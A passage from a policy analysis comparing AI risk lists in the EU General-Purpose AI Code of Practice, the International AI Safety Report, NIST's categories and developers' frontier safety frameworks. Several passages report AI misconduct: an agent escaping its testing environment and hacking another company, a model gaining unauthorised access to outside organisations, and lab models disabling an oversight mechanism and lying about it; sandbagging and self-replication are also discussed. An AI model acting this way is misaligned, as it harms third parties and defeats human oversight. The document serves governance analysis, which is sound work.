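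The third draft brought the sharpest dispute. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chairs received 336 submissions on the previous version. In the new draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a list of optional risks, together with privacy and other fundamental rights. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes their note that risk tiers had become mandatory only for the compulsory risks. *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample framework that the AI evaluation organisation METR based mainly on this draft, suggests that four compulsory risks remained. Its four headings match the four risks in the final text.

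Some of the members of the European Parliament and governments who negotiated the AI Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they wrote that they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary, and that narrowing an agreed law through a code of practice was dangerous and undemocratic. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the four working groups, also objected to the downgrading.

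In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups wrote that, in practice, outside evaluators would examine only the risks a provider had chosen to identify. They added that providers could argue they need not tell the companies building on their models about an optional risk they had not selected.

The chairs, as quoted by CDT, answered that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They mentioned EU law on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. CDT replied that these laws leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to AI systems, not the models inside them. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a model provider that runs no such service is exempt. CDT's reply weakens the chairs' case, but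 it does not show that a developer could adequately assess rights risks before anyone uses the model.

Hugging Face, by contrast, warned in its *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft that even the shorter compulsory list would exclude smaller developers and researchers from the field. This warning is weaker if the chairs were right to expect the safety chapter to cover so few providers.

The final text keeps the four compulsory risks but withdraws part of the third draft's procedure. It replaces the list of optional risks with examples that a signatory must draw on when it searches for risks, and it makes tiers the default for every systemic risk. The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities became one of the essential characteristics. Discrimination did not regain its compulsory status. Automated AI research lost its separate entry after the first draft, but the definition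 of loss of control now covers AI that creates or improves other AI on its own.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has done since

Companies that had signed the whole Code, according to the Commission's August 2025 list, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign. A different code, on labelling AI-generated content, has over 180 signatories, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

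*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Sixty independent experts on a new Scientific Panel support the AI Office and national authorities, and people can report suspected breaches through complaint and whistleblower tools, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

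When enforcement began, the Commission said that providers of the most advanced models must address the four specified risks and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security. This does not make threats to fundamental rights a fifth compulsory risk, but it suggests that the AI Office may ask signatories how they considered rights when identifying candidate systemic risks.

The office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he may have seen the requests. He reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55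 of the Act, which include assessing and mitigating those risks.

Mondaq describes one set of requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after a model's release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Such requests come before any formal proceedings and are not a finding that a company broke the law. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of a model.

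OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had to answer the EU AI Office's questions about safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests concerned two incidents that summer: an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents.

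The OpenAI incident would also be hard to place under a single specified risk. The Code defines cyber offence as enabling attacks, which most naturally describes a model that helps a human attacker. An agent that leaves its testing environment and attacks another company also raises the question of whether its developer could reliably direct it, which falls under loss of control. A signatory has to assess both risks, but a test of how well a model helps hackers might not reveal whether it would attack on its own.

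etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the German technology site Heise, reports that a Commission spokesman told providers it was high time they got their most advanced models under control. The Commission is building secure test environments of its own, so that it can examine such models without relying only on what their developers report.

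## How the International AI Safety Report groups risks

Unlike the Code, the International AI Safety Report imposes no duties, and it sorts risks by how the harm comes about. The 2026 edition divides eight risks into three groups. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Malfunctions are failures or unexpected behaviour that do damage. Systemic risks arise from AI's wide use across society. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some risks belong in more than one group.

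The evidence for the eight risks comes from research published before December 2025, and its strength varies. Bengio and colleagues call it robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

### Malicious use

The category "AI-generated content and criminal activity" includes fraud, blackmail, defamation and non-consensual sexual images. Researchers have documented many cases. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. But nobody knows how common these crimes are, because most figures come from databases of reported incidents, and victims may be too embarrassed to come forward.

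"Influence and manipulation" covers AI-generated content that changes what people believe or do, often without their full awareness. There is plenty of laboratory evidence for this. In one experiment, people's beliefs about trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they interacted with an AI system, compared with 9 points after interacting with another person. Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited. AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media, and distributing a message often costs more than producing it.

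The International AI Safety Report cites strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The report leaves open whether AI has made attacks more frequent, because a rise in recorded attacks may also reflect better detection. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish on its own. Their assessment predates the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face in summer 2026.

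The category "Biological and chemical risks" covers AI help with developing these weapons. It is narrower than the CBRN entries in NIST's list and the Code, which also include radiological and nuclear weapons. AI models score highly on tests of relevant knowledge, and OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. It is much less clear how much this ability would help someone build a weapon. "Uplift" studies compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no benefit from the model, but a more recent one found a substantial benefit. Laws and treaties limit what researchers can test, so they often use similar but harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

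### Malfunctions

"Reliability challenges" include invented facts, faulty computer code and misleading medical advice. Researchers have documented these failures well, and in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. There is less evidence about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, because evaluators lack standard tests of their reliability. There is even less about groups of agents that pass errors to one another.

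The International AI Safety Report describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Code's definition does not require control to be this hard to regain. To cause a loss of control, an AI system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity.

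The evidence for loss of control comes mainly from laboratories. When researchers in one test told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. According to the International AI Safety Report, AI systems at the time of writing lacked the capabilities to cause a real loss of control, and experts disagree about whether future systems will have them. The report classes the risk as a malfunction, but notes that a person could also direct a system to undermine control, which would make it malicious use as well.

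### Systemic risks

"Labour market impacts" covers job losses, lower wages and changing demand for skills. The evidence so far is mixed, and economists disagree about how large the effects will be.

"Risks to human autonomy" includes declining skills, excessive trust in automated advice and emotional dependence on chatbots. One study found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Bengio and colleagues regard the evidence on AI companions as early and mixed, because some studies link heavy use to greater loneliness while others find that chatbots relieve it.

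This category also covers part of what people sometimes call loss of control. In a footnote, the International AI Safety Report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by handing over too many important decisions. The report discusses the passive kind partly under autonomy, so a reader who looks for loss of control only under malfunctions would miss that discussion.

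### How the list has changed

Bengio's interim report of May 2024 and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), each had thirteen risk sections. The table shows which subjects had their own section in each edition.

| Subject | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content that harms individuals | Yes | Yes | Yes, with criminal activity |
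| Manipulation | Yes, with disinformation | Yes, of public opinion | Yes, with influence |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, as dual-use science | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | Yes, as faulty products | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labour markets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global AI divide | Yes | Yes, in research and development | No |
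| Market concentration and single points of failure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human autonomy | No | No | Yes |

The 2026 edition drops six of the 2025 edition's sections and adds one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the narrower scope in a footnote and give bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics the 2025 edition also covered. The footnote does not mention the global AI divide or market concentration.

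The report still mentions the dropped subjects but no longer reviews the evidence on each one separately. A table of reliability failures includes biased medical information and an AI agent that exposed a user's private image. Copyright comes up in a discussion of developers' secrecy about training data, and the labour market section considers inequality between countries.

The manipulation section broadened over the same period. Researchers had turned from misleading content broadcast at scale to subtler effects, such as emotional exploitation and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). This shift is probably why the heading no longer refers to public opinion.

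### Why the writers narrowed the scope

In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio says the team chose to focus on emerging risks after extensive consultation, because uncertainty is high at the frontier of AI capabilities and rigorous analysis is especially valuable there. The report calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

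The International AI Safety Report also refers to the Bletchley Declaration, issued after the 2023 summit. Its signatories highlighted safety risks from frontier AI, including misuse and problems of control, and separately recognised wider concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy. The report is meant to complement other assessments of these wider concerns, particularly the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

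The International AI Safety Report concentrates on questions where scientific understanding is thinnest, whereas NIST's evidence test leads to almost the opposite focus. This helps explain why the Report has a section on loss of control but not on bias, while NIST's list has a category for bias but not for loss of control.

However, the focus on emerging risks does not fully explain the selection. The free, simple tools that make fake sexual images are hardly at the frontier of AI, and the International AI Safety Report describes their harm as well documented. People in aviation also trusted automated systems too much long before chatbots existed. These risks may qualify because advances in AI make them worse, but that could also be true of bias and privacy risks. The wish to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work probably influenced the selection as much as the definition of emerging risks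 did.

### What this means for NIST's grouping

NIST's optional grouping in footnote 5 drew on the interim report, but the systemic groups in the footnote and the current Report now have no subject in common. The Report no longer has a section on any of the three subjects in NIST's systemic group (privacy, the environment and intellectual property). NIST has no category for labour markets, and the footnote puts its closest category to autonomy, Human-AI Configuration, under malicious use.

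An organisation that uses NIST's list and looks to the Report for evidence therefore has to go back to the January 2025 edition, finished on 5 December 2024, for privacy, copyright, bias or the environment. For cyberattacks or biological weapons, it can use evidence that is a year newer.

### The case for and against a narrower report

The speed of AI development is a good reason to cover fewer subjects, because a team of just over 30 writers can keep eight current more easily than thirteen. The team published two updates between the full editions. The first, on capabilities, appeared on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. In October, the team thought the field was moving too fast for a single annual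 report, according to *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview Transformer published at the launch of the second edition.

The narrower scope also makes the Report less useful as a general guide. A minister who reads only the 2026 edition will learn a lot about biological weapons but little about discrimination, although automated decisions may already affect many more people. The split can also hide connections between risks. For example, poor privacy protection may make manipulation easier, because criminals can use personal data to write more convincing fraudulent messages.

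Market concentration is a particularly awkward omission from the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition had a section on it, and the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw's foreword to the 2026 edition lists concentration of power among the subjects the Report reviews. Bengio told Transformer that AI could help companies create or preserve monopolies and help politicians tighten their hold on power, and that these issues get less attention than they deserve. He was talking about the media and the public, and did not criticise the Report. The 2026 edition touches on concentration of power in a box about tampering, which discusses whether a small group could gain covert influence over highly capable models.

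The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had not yet published its assessment of the wider concerns when the second edition appeared in February 2026. It released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), which lists Bengio and Maria Ressa as the panel's co-chairs. The *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains, whose titles include environmental implications, human rights and child safety. None of the titles mentions copyright or privacy, although privacy could come under human rights.

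Like the Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers security, reliability and autonomy, and it describes much the same evidence dilemma. The panel calls its preliminary report the beginning of its work and plans to publish its next annual report in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

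## Which risks developers' safety frameworks cover

Most AI developers' frontier safety frameworks list two to four severe risks, fewer than the eight risks in the Report. The company that names those risks usually also runs the tests and judges the results.

Anthropic and OpenAI published the earliest safety frameworks in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish one, and others made the same promise later. Twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that had made the promise but published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

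### How a framework works

A developer starts with a few domains in which its models might contribute to a catastrophe and uses threat modelling to work out how each catastrophe could happen. For a biological weapon, analysts might list the steps that now stop amateurs, such as obtaining and growing a pathogen, and ask which of them a chatbot could make easier. The developer uses the answers to set a capability threshold and design tests for it.

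The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that work in sequence. A model crosses the first when it has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released it without further safeguards. The second concerns the risk that remains with safeguards in place and determines whether the developer may release the model or train it further, so a model that crosses the first threshold can still be released.

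OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model is in the second tier if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It is in the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention.

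Developers also try to leave a safety margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

The result also depends on what the developer compares the model with. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, keeps the standard the same whatever competitors do. With a marginal baseline, the developer counts only the danger its model adds to what is already available. This is more realistic, since withholding an ability that anyone can download elsewhere does little good. But if several companies each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the total danger can grow even though no model may cross a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk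 creep" and says developers have not settled how to deal with it.

### The criteria for including a risk

According to The Decoder, OpenAI includes a capability in its main framework only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible.

The Frontier Model Forum describes four features that make a risk suitable for a framework:

- **Added risk.** The model makes the harm more likely or worse than existing tools do.
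- **Severity and scale.** The harm could affect many people or cause large economic damage, in the tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility.** There is a believable path to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- **Speed and irreversibility.** The harm could come too quickly for a response, or be impossible to undo.

OpenAI is a member of the Forum, so the similarity between their criteria is unsurprising. The main difference is that OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable. It puts capabilities that are less understood or less testable into separate "Research Categories". These include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without human help, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs badly on a test.

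OpenAI's requirement resembles NIST's evidence test, but it calls for a way to test the model rather than evidence about the risk itself. OpenAI can therefore track AI that improves itself before it has caused any damage, and NIST can list a harm such as emotional dependence on chatbots even if no developer has a good test for it.

Developers also differ on how severe a harm must be for their frameworks to cover it. OpenAI's governance framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses much larger disasters, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The two companies can therefore mean very different levels of harm when they call a risk catastrophic.

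There is a good case for keeping the lists short, because halting development is expensive and makes most sense for harms that nobody could put right afterwards. The Forum says many developers manage a broader range of risks through other policies, and that governments generally recognise the dangers the frameworks cover. Established international laws and norms also cover some of these dangers, which is less true of harms that people judge differently from one culture to another.

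The criterion of speed and irreversibility can exclude a gradual harm, however many people it affects. Bias in millions of hiring decisions, for example, may do great damage without any single event that would count as a catastrophe. The requirement that a risk be measurable can also keep a serious danger off the main list because the science of testing for it is young. OpenAI's Research Categories partly solve this problem, but the risks in them do not get the same thresholds and safeguards as those on the main list.

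### What the twelve frameworks cover

Bengio and colleagues list the risks in twelve frameworks as they stood in 2025. The table below sorts those risks into five groups.

| Company | Biological or CBRN weapons | Cyber offence | Autonomy, automated AI research or loss of control | Manipulation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Under assessment | Yes | No | No |
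| Cohere | No | Malware | No | No | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Naver | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Total** | **11** | **10, or 11 with Cohere** | **9** | **3** | **2** |

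The three most common risk groups match the domains on which the Frontier Model Forum saw a consensus emerging in June 2025, as well as three of the Code's four compulsory risks. The fourth, harmful manipulation, appears in only three of the twelve frameworks.

The totals don't show differences in scope. Meta covers chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. OpenAI tracks AI that improves itself, while Naver uses the broader heading of loss of control. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, puts manipulation under the same heading as autonomous operation.

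NVIDIA and Cohere are the main exceptions to the focus on sudden catastrophes. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside cyber offence, CBRN weapons and manipulation. It gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5. For models that score 5, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed risk assessment.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, departs further from the usual list. It divides harms into malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and ordinary use, such as illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. It then judges how likely and severe a harm is in the setting where a customer uses the model, since the same model can pose different risks in a bank and a school. This approach is closer to NIST's than to the larger developers'.

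According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers studies of these dangers too immature and often lacking in clear theory or tested methods. NIST gave similar reasons for leaving out speculative risks. Cohere's position is reasonable if a framework should cover only well-documented harms, but less convincing if the framework is meant to prepare for abilities that models do not have yet.

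### How the lists have changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all revised their lists. The table compares Anthropic's version 2.2 of May 2025 with version 3.4, OpenAI's 2023 framework with its 2025 revision, and Google's version 2.0 of February 2025 with version 3.1.

| Framework | Added | Dropped | Renamed, narrowed or merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Cyber operations; radiological and nuclear weapons | Automated AI research became automated research in several key fields |
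| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Research Categories | Persuasion | CBRN became biological and chemical; model autonomy became AI self-improvement |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Harmful manipulation | None | Misalignment merged with automated AI research |

The other frameworks may also have changed since 2025. The earlier table shows those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI as Bengio and colleagues recorded them.

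#### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as Tracked Categories. It no longer tracks persuasion, which was included in OpenAI's first framework, from 2023. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it wanted to focus more sharply on the risks that mattered most.

Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety and security experts were split on the revision as a whole, with some welcoming its clearer categories and attention to autonomous replication. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi complained, under a heading that joked about persuasion, that OpenAI had "downgraded and excluded" key risk areas.

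Google did the opposite five months later, adding harmful manipulation to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's definition, which concerns models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this ability, including studies with human participants.

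OpenAI brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal duties and covers the Code's four compulsory risks. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company now has two risk lists with different purposes.

OpenAI still treats manipulation differently from the other three. It has published no risk tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand, particularly for influence operations.

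Whether OpenAI is right depends partly on what makes such operations succeed. If the hard part is reaching an audience, as Bengio and colleagues' evidence on distribution costs suggests, a laboratory test of persuasive skill will miss much of the danger. But in several experiments, researchers have measured how far a conversation with a model shifts people's beliefs. Monitoring also works only where the developer can see how people use the model, and it may not be able to if someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere. A developer could reasonably do both, since Google's tests and OpenAI's monitoring address different parts of the problem.

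The lack of tiers may also conflict with the Code, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks. But OpenAI describes its governance framework as the public summary of the document it prepares for the EU, and the full version may contain tiers that the summary omits.

#### Autonomy and AI research

Developers have repeatedly changed this part of their lists, partly because it covers two different dangers. AI could speed up research so much that people cannot manage the consequences, even if it does exactly what its developer asks. An AI system could also act against its developer's wishes and evade control.

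Anthropic's original policy had a threshold for autonomous replication. In October 2024, the company turned this into a "checkpoint" that prompts further tests, because it had concluded that abilities at that level did not require stronger safeguards. At the same time, it added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development. The current policy has one threshold for automated research and another for misaligned systems that could commit sabotage in important settings, such as inside an AI company.

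Anthropic considers the research threshold crossed if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. To meet the second condition, the pace must be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase and that further acceleration will follow.

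Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain in one year.

Anthropic (2026) clarified that the threshold refers to the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers, after readers found an earlier wording ambiguous. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI but the overall pace stayed the same. Under a strict reading, a large contribution from AI could therefore fail to meet the threshold if other sources of progress slowed down. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement, which it admits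 has been difficult to define.

Google used to list misalignment separately but now combines it with automated AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that the ability to automate AI research can increase several other risks, including misalignment and misuse. The framework also introduces "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act undetected and understand its circumstances.

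A member of GovAI welcomed the earlier warning in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but found the definition of the new level too vague. A model reaches this level when Google cannot rule out that the model might significantly undermine human control. The GovAI member objected that Google had not explained which tests would settle this.

#### Cyber and nuclear risks at Anthropic

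In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company was assessing cyber operations. Version 3.4 of the policy has no threshold for any of these risks. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one applies to a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. The higher one applies to a model that can replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, with possible consequences as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse.

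Anthropic does not explain in its changelog why it dropped the other risks. OpenAI also leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of its Tracked Categories, and partly explains why in its governance framework. It says that much of the necessary information is classified, the materials are hard to obtain, and outsiders cannot fully study how to build a nuclear weapon. These reasons may help explain Anthropic's decision on nuclear weapons, but they do not apply to cyberattacks, which companies can test in simulated networks.

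Although its Responsible Scaling Policy omits cyber offence, Anthropic must still assess that risk because it signed the Code. The company says it deals with additional regulatory duties in separate documents. It leaves less catastrophic harms to its usage policy and other research.

#### What Anthropic now promises

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following by itself.

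Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops developing AI while less careful ones continue, the world may end up less safe. The companies with the weakest protections would determine how fast development proceeds, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument has some merit, but any company with competitors could use it to justify continuing.

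Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their safety measures. It may pause in other circumstances but does not commit to it. The policy also requires risk reports every three to six months, which should give outsiders more information even when they cannot enforce a pause.

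### How well the frameworks identify risks

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much the twelve frameworks commit developers to do. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, safeguards and internal oversight, each of which counts for a quarter of the total.

The researchers scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

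| Company | Overall score | Score for identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **16%** |

No company came close to the standard, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge was aspirational. Their comparison between companies is more useful. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. Many developers could therefore improve a good deal without new research by copying what their competitors already promise.

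Most companies scored poorly on explaining why they chose their risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying what they left out. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk, such as OpenAI's requirement that it be plausible and measurable, but neither showed why the risks it excluded did not meet them.

Scores for finding unknown risks were even lower, between 0% and 10% for every company, because none committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones. But testers whose instructions cover only biological weapons and cyberattacks are unlikely to discover a different dangerous ability.

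Developers may do more to find new risks than they promise. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers study how people use released models and consult experts from fields outside their current risk lists. Google says in its 2026 framework that it uses internal taxonomies and outside research to look for risks, and that it continues to assess whether to add domains to its list. These practices could reveal a neglected danger, but outsiders cannot learn from such general statements how often a company looks or what it would do with a finding.

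Stelling and colleagues belong to SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and they ranked G42 third. They disclose this, but it is a reason to treat the ranking with caution. They also scored Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite, so its first place may not apply to the current version.

Different methods can also produce very different rankings. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, another assessment project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks and gave Meta credit for describing specific routes to catastrophe. Other assessments also considered safety research and the test results developers had published.

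Developers that make strong commitments do not always follow good practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had committed to sharing such results. They add that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

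Companies that signed the Code must look for other risks anyway, and the AI Office can check their unredacted frameworks. Outsiders who see only the public versions cannot tell whether a company scored low because its process is poor or because it has not disclosed that process.

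## The twelve categories mapped across the other lists

The crosswalk below sets each of NIST's twelve categories beside the nearest entries in the Code, the Report and the developers' frameworks. It compares definitions, not headings, by the following rule:

- A match is full if neither side covers an important class of cases that the other leaves out.
- A match is partial if the two sides overlap. The table then names the wider side, or gives "mixed" where each covers something the other lacks.
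- A match is absent if no entry on the other list deals with the subject. A passing mention does not count, but several entries can together make one match.

"Source" marks items that the European Commission's Code lists as possible causes of systemic risk rather than as risks. The last column uses the twelve frameworks as Bengio and colleagues recorded them in 2025.

| NIST category | The Code: specified risks | The Code: other examples and sources | The Report (2026) | Developers' frameworks |
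|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN Information or Capabilities | Partial, Code wider: CBRN, including accidents | Partial, Code wider: CBRN and other weapon capabilities (source) | Partial, NIST wider: biological and chemical risks | Partial, NIST wider: severe weapons risks, in 11 of 12 |
| 2. Confabulation | Absent | Partial, Code wider: false content; tendency to "hallucinate" (source) | Partial, Report wider: reliability challenges | Absent |
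| 3. Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Absent | Partial, mixed: illegal, violent, hateful or radicalising content | Partial, mixed: criminal activity; manipulation | Absent |
| 4. Data Privacy | Absent | Full: privacy and personal data | Absent | Absent |
| 5. Environmental Impacts | Absent | Partial, Code wider: the environment | Absent | Absent |
| 6. Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Absent | Partial, NIST wider: non-discrimination; discriminatory bias (source) | Absent | Partial, NIST wider: discrimination, in 2 of 12 |
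| 7. Human-AI Configuration | Absent | Partial, mixed: public mental health; inappropriate use (source) | Partial, mixed: human autonomy | Absent |
| 8. Information Integrity | Partial, mixed: harmful manipulation | Partial, mixed: false content; democratic processes | Partial, mixed: influence and manipulation | Partial, mixed: manipulation, in 3 of 12 |
| 9. Information Security | Partial, NIST wider: cyber offence | Partial, NIST wider: offensive cyber skills, model theft and weak security (sources) | Full: cyberattacks, with phishing under criminal activity | Partial, NIST wider: cyber offence, in 10 or 11 of 12 |
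| 10. Intellectual Property | Absent | Absent; the Code has a separate copyright chapter | Absent | Absent |
| 11. Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Absent | Partial, NIST wider: child sexual abuse material and intimate images | Partial, Report wider: AI-generated content and criminal activity | Partial, NIST wider: child sexual exploitation, in Cohere's only |
| 12. Value Chain and Component Integration | Absent | Partial, mixed: lack of transparency (source) | Absent | Absent |

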